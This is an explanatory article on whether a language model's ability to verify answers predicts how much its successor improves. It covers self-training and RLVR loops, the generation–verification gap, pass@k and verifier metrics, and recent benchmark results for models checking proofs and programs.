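# Does a model's ability to verify answers predict what its successor will do better?

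## How a verifier helps train the next model

Companies build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers make the base model useful. For mathematics, programming and other work with right and wrong answers, much of post-training now uses answers that the model wrote itself. A verifier picks out the answers worth learning from. It can be the model itself, a separate model trained to grade, or a program that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests.

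This suggests that we can forecast where the next model will improve by finding problems where the current model can tell right answers from wrong ones but can't reliably produce right ones.

Suppose a model solves a certain type of geometry problem 30% of the time. When it checks finished solutions, it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If it writes 1,000 solutions, about 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. It accepts 270 of the correct ones and 140 of the wrong ones, so about 66% of the 410 accepted solutions are correct. A successor that learned to imitate the accepted solutions perfectly would solve the problems about 66% of the time, up from 30%, without anyone supplying an answer key. If the model had also accepted 90% of the wrong solutions, only 30% of the accepted solutions would be correct, and a successor trained on them would do no better than the original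 model.

Real models do seem to have some of this ability. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on very hard open-ended mathematics, had three models grade the steps of their own solutions and compared the grades with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a slightly better result than it looks, because a model that accepted every step would score exactly its own solve rate. (Where most of the steps are wrong, though, a model could also beat its solve rate by rejecting everything.)

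### The training loop

Most of the methods share one loop, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, set out for the case where a model judges its own answers:

1. The current model writes many answers to each problem (128 in their experiments).
2. A verifier judges each answer.
3. The developer keeps the accepted answers and drops the rest, which is rejection sampling, or else gives each answer a reward.
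4. Training makes the kept or rewarded answers more likely.
5. The updated model starts again at step 1.

The loop can stall at several points. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, no verifier can select a good one. If the verifier can't tell good from bad, selection does nothing. And the updated model may fail to absorb what the selection found. Song and colleagues put the last two into one inequality:

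successor's score − current model's score ≥ generation–verification gap − update error

The generation–verification gap is the rise in expected score from reweighting the current model's answers by the verifier's judgments, before any training. In the geometry example, it is 36 points. The update error is the largest possible difference between the trained successor's score and the reweighted answers' score. If this error is small, a forecaster can estimate the next round's gain from the current model.

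Using the inequality to infer good verification from an observed gain can be misleading. In one experiment, Song and colleagues saw two models improve by more than their gap in the first round. The extra gain in score came from learning to put answers in the format that the benchmark required, and had nothing to do with the verifier's skill at mathematics.

Three kinds of method run this loop differently. Self-training works in rounds. In each round, a fixed model writes a batch of answers, and the accepted ones then become examples to imitate in training. *STaR* (2022), an early example, trained a model on its own worked solutions when they reached the known answer. Expert iteration adds a search procedure, such as looking ahead through possible moves in a board game, so that the model learns to imitate better answers than it gives unaided. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards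 (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), uses a checker to score each attempt and makes high-scoring attempts more likely, drawing new attempts from the model as it changes.

These families of methods are closely related. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes self-training and expert iteration in a single mathematical framework. According to the paper, they differ from standard reinforcement learning mainly in sampling from the previous round's model instead of the latest one. For expert iteration, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) had already identified much the same two quantities as Song and colleagues. The gap between the model and its search-assisted version limits how much a round can improve the model, and the quality of imitation determines how close the new model gets to that limit.

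The loop can improve a model substantially. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model by RLVR, with 16 attempts per question scored by simple rules, mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also used rejection sampling and a stage with trained graders to produce the finished R1 model, so several of these methods can be used to train a single released model.

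### Pass@1 and pass@k

The loop draws many attempts at each problem, so a forecaster also needs to know the chance that at least one of them is correct. This is called pass@k, where k is the number of sampled answers, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability 0.3, pass@k is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.30 for one attempt, 0.76 for four and 0.97 for ten.

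A verifier can help one model much more than another with the same accuracy. Say model A solves every problem in a test 30% of the time, while model B always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven. Both have a pass@1 of 0.30, but at ten attempts A reaches 0.97 and B is still at 0.30. A good verifier can often pick out a correct answer from A's attempts, but even a perfect one can't improve B's score, because B's attempts at any given problem are either all correct or all wrong. Pass@k at large k is therefore the practical estimate of coverage, the probability that a model assigns to correct full solutions.

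To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, researchers usually draw n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If three of ten answers are correct, pass@5 is estimated as 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. The better estimator still needs independent draws and a reasonably large n, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out.

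Pass@1 and pass@k can also move in opposite directions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of reach, and warns that training often raises reliability while reducing reach. A forecast that the successor will improve is therefore incomplete without a value of k.

### Three meanings of verification ability

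The geometry example relied on self-verification, the model's judgment of its own answers. People who discuss verification and AI progress often mean a different kind of verification, and the two kinds can lead to opposite forecasts.

Models tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models the same wrong answers to questions about medical images and hid which model had written each one. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models also tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves or closely related models. A forecaster who tests a model on grading other models' work will therefore probably overestimate what the model can learn from grading its own.

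A trained grader is a separate model that brings in information from outside the solver (the model producing the answers). For general helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* used a grader trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. Replacing that grader with a better one changes the forecast of what the next model will do better, even though the solver is the same. The distinction between a grader and self-verification has since become less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the solver itself as the grader on tasks that rules can't check, and training its grading and answering abilities together.

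The remaining meaning is how checkable the task is, by any means. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a new diet as one that is easy to propose but takes years to test. Preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for many programming problems. Under Wei's "verifier's law", checkability is the main guide to what AI will learn. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy takes a similar view of which jobs AI will affect, and calls verifiability the "new most predictive feature" to look at (reposted in Willison 2025).

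A model may be unable to check its own answers even on a task that a short program can check, such as sudoku. A forecast based on whether a program can check the answers would be optimistic for every model. Song and colleagues gave four-by-four sudoku puzzles to four sizes of Qwen-2, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three smaller models had a generation–verification gap of about zero when they judged their own grids. Only the largest, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), could use its own checking. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and its gap was 17 points.

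On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, by contrast, the same four models had gaps below one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. This makes sense because a model that doesn't know a fact can't learn it by rereading its own answer. From self-verification alone, we would forecast no improvement. Yet trivia is easy to check for anyone who has the answer, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave models a clear advantage on Natural Questions at up to 64 attempts. The advantage shrank towards 256 attempts, which suggests that the training mostly made facts already in the model easier to retrieve. These were different experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it still shows that a low self-verification score doesn't rule out a gain when something other than the model checks the answers.

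### Two meanings of "next"

The successor can be the same model after another training round. The loop's arithmetic applies most directly in this case because size and architecture stay fixed. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models this case. In its model, the gap between solving and verifying ability drives each round's improvement, so progress slows as the gap narrows.

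The successor can also be the next released version, which is what most people care about, but then nearly everything changes at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters against 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2, a different architecture, and a post-training process in which a form of imitation learning replaced one of the reinforcement learning stages. Some of its gains came before post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, between the two base models, scores rose from 28.3% to 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, and from 60.5% to 64.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The larger gain was in factual recall, the sort of task where Song and colleagues found almost no self-verification gap. Nobody published that gap for V3.2, but measuring it probably would not have predicted this result.

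Developers also target the current model's weaknesses when they train the next one. The Chinese company Zhipu AI reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that it chose problems for reinforcement learning in mathematics and science that the earlier GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved, but that stronger models from other companies could solve. If GLM-5 then improves on such problems, a forecast based on what GLM-4.7 could verify but not solve may look accurate partly because Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on problems of that kind. GLM-4.7's own samples would also have given a forecaster little evidence about the problems it never solved.

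### What a successful forecast must do

The quantity to predict is how much a model gains from training, which is much harder to predict than its score afterwards. If ten models each gained exactly ten points, their old scores would predict their new scores perfectly but would not help predict differences in gain, because there would be none. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards, but this does not show that they gained more.

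*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well signals available before training predict a model's gains and its final accuracy. The study covered two small base models and eighteen post-training runs by various groups, using competition problems that the base model solved at most about 10% of the time. Independent runs on the same base model tended to improve on the same problems, so the gains were at least partly predictable. Signals such as the base model's pass rate and the likelihood it gave to a correct solution accounted for 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains on the two models, and 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy.

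Duan didn't test a verification score, so the study leaves the main question open, but it does provide baselines for such a score to beat. The most obvious is present accuracy, because a model at 95% has little room to improve and a model at 0% may have nothing to build on. In Duan's data, the base pass rate predicted gains only weakly, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29, though the narrow range of problems probably lowered those numbers. Present accuracy can also be misleading about final performance. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that the model with the best scores before reinforcement learning may not have the best scores after it, and recommends using pass@k at large k instead. In Duan's study, the gains from one existing run on the same base model predicted a new run's gains better than any signal available before training, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34.

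The past trend is the other rival to verification as a predictor. If scores on a benchmark have risen five points with each release, a forecaster can guess five more without measuring verification. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that such extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but a much poorer one for tasks that it can't yet do. Verification would be most valuable for tasks that AI can't yet do, where the trend line is flat at zero. But it may also be hardest to use there, if the small models' trouble with sudoku is typical.

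A fair test would compare tasks that match in the current model's accuracy and recent trend but differ in how well the model, its grader or its checker can verify answers. If verification ability helps predict gains beyond what accuracy and trend already predict, the successor should improve more on the tasks with better verification.

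## Measuring how well a model verifies

A forecaster needs a way to score verification before testing whether it predicts a successor's gains. Scoring by accuracy, the share of a verifier's verdicts that are right, can rank the worse of two verifiers higher.

A verifier's accuracy can be split into two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's index, or J, is TPR minus FPR. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, while one that accepts everything or flips a coin has a J of 0.

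How much a verifier helps also depends on the solver. If the solver is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The verifier gain is precision minus p.

Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time, as in the geometry example, but the verifier is slightly worse, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. About 63% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 33 points, and the verifier's accuracy is 80%. If the solver is instead right 90% of the time and the verifier is more lenient, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.5, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 855 of the 900 correct ones and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is higher, at 90.5%, but the gain is under 5 points.

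Most of that 90.5% is the solver's doing. A verifier that accepted every answer would score 90% here and add nothing. Swapping the two verifiers makes the problem plainer:

| Solver's accuracy | Verifier | Verifier's accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Strict (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) | 80% | 63% | 33 points |
| 30% | Lenient (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.5) | 63.5% | 45% | 15 points |
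| 90% | Strict (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) | 80% | 97% | 7 points |
| 90% | Lenient (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.5) | 90.5% | 94% | 4 points |

With the stronger solver, the less accurate verifier gives the larger gain.

But a good verifier can still produce a small gain. In both of the original cases, the verifier cut the share of wrong answers by nearly half, from 70% to 37% and from 10% to 5.5%. The stronger solver had less room to improve. A forecaster who compares verifier gains across tasks where the solver's accuracy differs will partly be measuring that difference.

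J is also limited, because it can be low even when precision is high. A verifier that accepts 10% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a J of only 0.09, but its precision with the 30% solver is 81%. It accepts fewer than four answers in a hundred, so the developer has to sample many answers.

Verifier gain can also overstate how much a verifier would help, because it pools all the problems in a test. Even a perfect verifier can't improve the model described earlier, which always solves three problems in ten and never the other seven. But that verifier would accept only correct answers, so precision would be 100% and the verifier gain 70 points. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing precision separately for each problem and using a random answer when the verifier rejects every answer to a problem. On its measure, the gain for this model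 is zero, which is the right value for forecasting.

### Models checking their own answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which introduced verifier gain, measured it for 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and a set of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The nine benchmarks were sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. Each verifier received a problem and an answer, and reasoned in writing before judging whether the answer was correct.

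The study first tested whether its formula for verifier gain predicts actual improvement in accuracy. Twelve models each served as solver and as verifier, which made 144 pairs. The solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer or ten attempts had passed. Verifier gain tracked the actual improvement, and more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected because the formula assumes unlimited attempts. The test did not include training a model on the accepted answers, so it links verifier gain to better selection of answers but does not show whether verifier gain predicts a better successor.

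Verification helped most when the solver and the verifier came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. Models that solved more problems were better at checking other families' answers, but they gained no more from checking their own, because they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Post-training raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average and also made them more useful as checkers of other families, but it reduced their gains from self-verification.

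Gains were also larger on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge. Matrix multiplication did not show these larger gains, presumably because checking a product takes about as much work as computing it. Self-verification helped little on any of the nine tasks.

This result is strange if verification ability drives improvement, because the models that had improved most gained the least from checking their own answers. The study proposes that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. A search of the models' written reasoning for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong" found at least one in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

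Suppose a solver's first drafts are right 30% of the time, and it redrafts until one passes its own check, which accepts 80% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones. Then 63% of its final answers are correct. If it checks those answers again and repeats the same judgments, it accepts all of them, so the measured gain is zero even though the first check raised accuracy by 33 points. If the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct. Gains near zero therefore suggest that a model's second check mostly repeats the errors of its first.

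The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A model can pause and write "wait" without catching a mistake, and the four families differ in much more than how often they pause.

If this is right, the generation–verification gap is a weaker forecasting signal. For an older model, a gap near zero suggests that self-training would help little. For a reasoning model, it may only mean that the model already checks its work while solving, so pass@1 includes the benefit of checking. The gap could then shrink from one released model to the next even as checking improved. Comparing a model's first drafts with its final answers would probably be more informative, though that is harder to measure.

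A model can still benefit from checking its own work when the check has some advantage over the first attempt. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of verification on long tasks, lists several such advantages. The model can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, focus entirely on one doubtful claim, use a tool to look that claim up, or follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. The same model can therefore have quite different verifier gains under different procedures, so a forecast should be based on the procedure the developer will use in training.

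### Bias towards one's own answers

Models accept their own wrong answers more often than their general leniency would explain. The odds reported in *Verification Mirage* already adjust for how lenient each verifier is overall and for wrong answers that tend to fool any verifier.

The verifiers in that experiment didn't know who had written each answer, so favouritism in the ordinary sense is an unlikely explanation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* points to similarity instead. It measured how closely two models' written solutions resembled each other, and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. A model that tends to make a certain faulty step is probably also more likely to accept that step when checking a solution.

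*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), however, found that four models showed little or no resistance to correcting their own drafts when a program had confirmed that the correction was right. This is compatible with the leniency finding, because accepting a correct fix is a different ability from noticing that one is needed. Self-verification depends on noticing, so the leniency still matters for a forecast.

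### Hard problems and strong solvers

A model's TPR and FPR both vary with the problem and with the solver, and Zhou and colleagues worked out which rate depends on which factor. They used 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o as both solvers and verifiers, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the whole group of models solved it.

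On harder problems, verifiers rejected more of the correct answers, which lowered the TPR, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. This is probably because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On a hard problem its own answer is usually wrong, so it rejects a correct answer that doesn't match. On some hard multiple-choice questions, this made verifiers worse than chance.

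That weakens the forecasting idea, which is about problems that a model can check but can't reliably solve. A model that checks answers by solving the problems itself can reliably check only the problems it can reliably solve.

The strength of the solver mainly affected the FPR. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. With an FPR of 83%, J can't be higher than 0.17 even if the verifier accepts every correct answer. The comparison used only problems on which every solver had made at least one mistake, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain why the strong solver's errors were harder to catch.

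The example solutions suggest why verifiers catch fewer errors from stronger solvers. Weak solvers contradict themselves, and a verifier can spot the contradiction without knowing the answer. A strong solver may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving one error in an otherwise coherent solution. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before judging showed the same pattern.

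As a result, verification helped weak and middling solvers most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the lead of Google's Gemma2-27B over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. A better verifier didn't always help. On medium problems, models that solved more also verified better. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of the TPR and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at around 65%, a J of about 0.3.

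### Checking a proof step by step

Final answers are easier to verify than proofs, because a verifier can re-solve the problem and compare answers. *Hard2Verify* collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

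The finding that these models grade their own steps more reliably than they write them rests on accuracy, with all its faults. The published scores for the full set of steps make it possible to work out the two rates:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps accepted (FPR) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 0.09 |

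Because 58% of the steps were correct, Llama-3.3-70B would have an accuracy of about 61% while catching only one error in ten. The weaker verifiers among the 29 that the study tested mostly failed this way, by accepting nearly every step. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72, so it had plenty of errors to find, but as a verifier it accepted more than half of the wrong steps it saw. The claim that models check steps more reliably than they write them looks sound for GPT-5, but for weaker models it depends a good deal on the choice of score.

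The open model gpt-oss-120b verified answers better when it reasoned for longer, rising from 61 to 75 on a score that combines both rates. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference.

### Frontier models in 2026

The newest measurements show that frontier models still verify imperfectly, and that the same model can be too lenient in one task and too strict in another. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had models judge 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral mathematics that experts had already marked. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave models a different job. For each of 222 tasks, such as fixing a bug or cancelling a booking, the model had to write a program that would accept any valid solution and reject the rest. Five models took both tests:

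| Model | Proofs: TPR | Proofs: FPR | Proofs: J | Programs: TPR | Programs: FPR | Programs: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 0.52 | 61.6% | 14.9% | 0.47 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 0.49 | 68.1% | 19.2% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 0.49 | 65.5% | 20.8% | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8% | 36.9% | 0.44 | 52.5% | 17.3% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 0.34 | 67.7% | 13.7% | 0.54 |

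Of the five models, Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest J on proofs and the highest on programs. Every model accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions when it wrote a program, but also rejected more of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra, which is not one of the five and is the most recent model in either test, had the highest J overall on the programs test, at 0.62.

The programs are strict because a model that writes a checker has to anticipate every valid solution in advance, whereas a model that judges a finished proof can respond to that proof. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88–96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected everything. An average TPR of 67% can therefore reflect a mixture of good checkers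 and useless ones, so a forecaster would need a breakdown by task to see where to expect progress.

Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts were inconsistent, so these proofs are harder to judge than a typical batch. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on olympiad proofs equivalent to a J ranging from 0.53 for a small open model to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3%, mainly because the model began to reject correct proofs. Combining twelve judgments, most of them from differently worded prompts, brought a small Qwen model up to the level of the frontier models. A low score may therefore be due more to a poor prompt than to a lack of ability.

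A model can also reach the right verdict by luck. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55% of all the flawed proofs for reasons that agreed with the experts'. The test shows that proving and verifying are partly separate skills. Across eleven models and a set of shared problems, better provers tended to reject more of the flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also tended to reject more of the valid ones, so the correlation between proving and overall verification was only 0.21.

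Human experts remain the standard. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and asked 20 models to grade them from 0 to 7. No model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which covers research-level mathematics, experts confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs that a model judge had accepted. This percentage measures precision, so it depends on the quality of the solver as well as the judge.

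The evidence is patchier outside mathematics. *Trust but Verify* (2026) paired GPT-5.5 as solver with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. GPT-5.5 answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, and 59.0% of the answers that the verifier passed were correct, which implies a TPR of about 67% and an FPR of about 39%. Accuracy among passed answers was higher than overall accuracy in mathematics (77% compared with 61%) but lower in engineering (31% compared with 40%), though engineering had only 25 questions. Because these figures pool different questions, part of the 13-point overall gain may come from the verifier passing answers to easier questions, which wouldn't help a successor with the rest.

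Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Today's errors and the successor's

All these scores measure how a verifier performs on existing models' errors. A forecast depends on how it will perform on the successor's errors, which will probably be harder to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that the most accurate ones tended to give the least useful explanations for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The problem was mostly in the explanations for wrong answers.

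The effect on a forecast can be large. For a solver that is right half the time and a verifier with a TPR of 0.95, the verifier gain is 25 points if the FPR is 0.32, as it was for Qwen2.5-72B on the weak solver's mathematics. The gain drops to 3 points if the successor's errors raise the FPR to 0.83, as the strong solver's did, even with the same verifier and solver accuracy.

Verifiers have already fallen behind in this way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained grader that scores solutions step by step, scored 78.3 on an older test of finding the first error in a solution, the best result among graders of its kind. On *Hard2Verify* it scored 37.3 at the same task. The newer test has harder problems as well as stronger solvers, so the drop can't all be due to subtler errors. But a developer moving to the next model usually faces both changes.

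With self-verification, the successor also becomes the new verifier, and it may be a better one. Whether the gap persists depends on whether the successor's checking improves faster than its errors become harder to spot, which a score for the current model can't show. A forecaster could get a rough idea by testing the current model on wrong answers from stronger existing models. Even this test would probably be too optimistic, because the successor is likely to share more of the current model's blind spots than an unrelated model does.

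## Self-training on answers the model accepts

The modern self-training loop began with *STaR*, which relied on known answers. It had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. Solutions that reached the known answer became training examples, and each round retrained the original model on the latest batch. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday life, and from 3.1% to 10.1% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics word problems.

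The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new training problems, because failed problems contribute nothing to training. To fix this, *STaR* also showed the model the correct answer to each failed problem and asked for reasoning that led to it. This raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, but the GSM8K score only to 10.7%.

Comparing answers with a key is also a poor test of reasoning. A model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time, and the bad reasoning behind those correct guesses then enters the training set. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes how errors in intermediate steps compound from round to round, and proposes checking the answer and also whether the steps are consistent.

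*STaR* suggested training without an answer key by treating the model's most common answer over many attempts as correct. The model then both produces the answers and judges them, so its progress depends on how accurate its judgments are. In this kind of training, the successor is the same model after another round.

### What one round can gain

The generation–verification gap, which Song and colleagues introduced, turns this dependence into a quantity that a forecaster can measure. Because the verifier's judgments reweight the answers to each problem separately, the gap avoids the pooling that can inflate verifier gain. Write S(current) for the current model's expected score, S(selected) for the expected score of the reweighted answers, and S(successor) for the score after training. The successor's improvement then splits exactly into two parts:

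S(successor) − S(current) = [S(selected) − S(current)] + [S(successor) − S(selected)]

The first bracket is the gap, and the second is what training added or lost when the model learned to imitate the selected answers. If the second bracket is at most the update error ε in absolute value, the improvement is between the gap minus ε, which is the lower bound given earlier, and the gap plus ε. For example, if the gap is 10 points and the update error is at most 2 points, the model improves by 8 to 12 points.

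This is the clearest sense in which verification predicts the next round, though the prediction is only as accurate as the estimate of ε. Song and colleagues note that the update error is often small when the model is flexible enough. The known exception is the formatting effect, and a forecaster could remove most of it by counting a correct number even if it is in the wrong format.

The forecaster also needs the correct answers to a sample of the problems, which the training loop doesn't need. Without them, the forecaster can't tell whether the selected answers are better.

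Like verifier gain, a gap in points depends partly on how much room the solver has left to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each problem, they divide the improvement from selection by the room that was left, and then average over problems:

relative gap = average of (selected score − current score) / (maximum score − current score)

In the geometry example, selection raised accuracy from 30% to 66% on problems of equal difficulty, so the relative gap is 36/70, or about 51%.

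### Which models and tasks have a gap

The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own answers in several ways. In the quickest, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In others, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score out of ten, or compared pairs of answers in a knockout tournament.

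With scores out of ten, the relative gap on GSM8K tended to rise with the amount of computation used in pre-training. The Qwen-2 models show the pattern:

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

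The gap in points shows no such trend, so the next round should add about as many points to the 7-billion-parameter model as to the 72-billion-parameter one.

Some of the rise in the relative gap may come simply from the solver's higher accuracy. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers r times as often as wrong ones, and all problems are equally hard. For a solver with accuracy p, the relative gap is then p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1)), which grows with p even if r stays the same. Setting r to 1.2 gives relative gaps of about 5%, 9%, 13% and 14% at the four accuracies in the table, close to the measured values for all but the smallest model. Larger models may therefore be no better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. They could still be better verifiers in general, since their own errors are subtler. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another, the gap grew with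 the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the solver.

The trend was also less reliable after post-training. It disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. It held in the chat versions of Llama-2, but there were only three models to compare. Nearly all the models that companies release have been through post-training, which limits how far the trend can be extrapolated to them.

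Song and colleagues' full results are more mixed than their conclusion that small models can't improve themselves. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model had gaps around or below zero. The equally small Qwen-2 model gained 3.4 points on GSM8K when it kept only the answers to which it gave the highest probability of being correct, but almost nothing when it wrote out a verdict. The Qwen-1.5 model with 14 billion parameters lost 5.6 points with the same probability filter and gained 1.8 with written verdicts. The forecast can therefore change from progress to decline depending on how the model gives its verdict.

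The results varied less on factual questions. Across 21 models, no gap on Natural Questions reached one point, and selection lowered one model's accuracy by 2.3 points. These tests used only the quick "Correct" probability, which was the less dependable method on mathematics, so a more careful check might do better. *The Future of Facts* (2026) has since studied the gap on factual questions specifically.

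Four-by-four sudoku produced the largest gaps and the most failures. Qwen-2 72B had a gap of 17 points, and Llama-3.1 70B, which solved only 1.7% of the puzzles unaided, had a gap of 5.5 points. Yet Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B, which are similar in size, had gaps slightly below zero, as did many smaller models. The fact that sudoku is easier to check than to solve therefore didn't predict which models would benefit. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw plenty of mathematics being checked during pre-training but very little sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they leave predicting which tasks a model can improve on to future work.

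### Why the gains stop

If one round can raise accuracy from 30% to 63%, it is natural to ask what ten rounds would do. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. Selection multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, that ratio is four, so if the successor imitates the accepted answers perfectly, each round multiplies its odds by four:

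| | Odds of a correct answer | Accuracy | Gain in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.43 | 30% | |
| After round 1 | 1.7 | 63% | 33 points |
| After round 2 | 6.9 | 87% | 24 points |
| After round 3 | 27 | 96% | 9 points |

The gains shrink even though the verifier is as good in the third round as in the first, so shrinking gains alone are not evidence that verification is failing.

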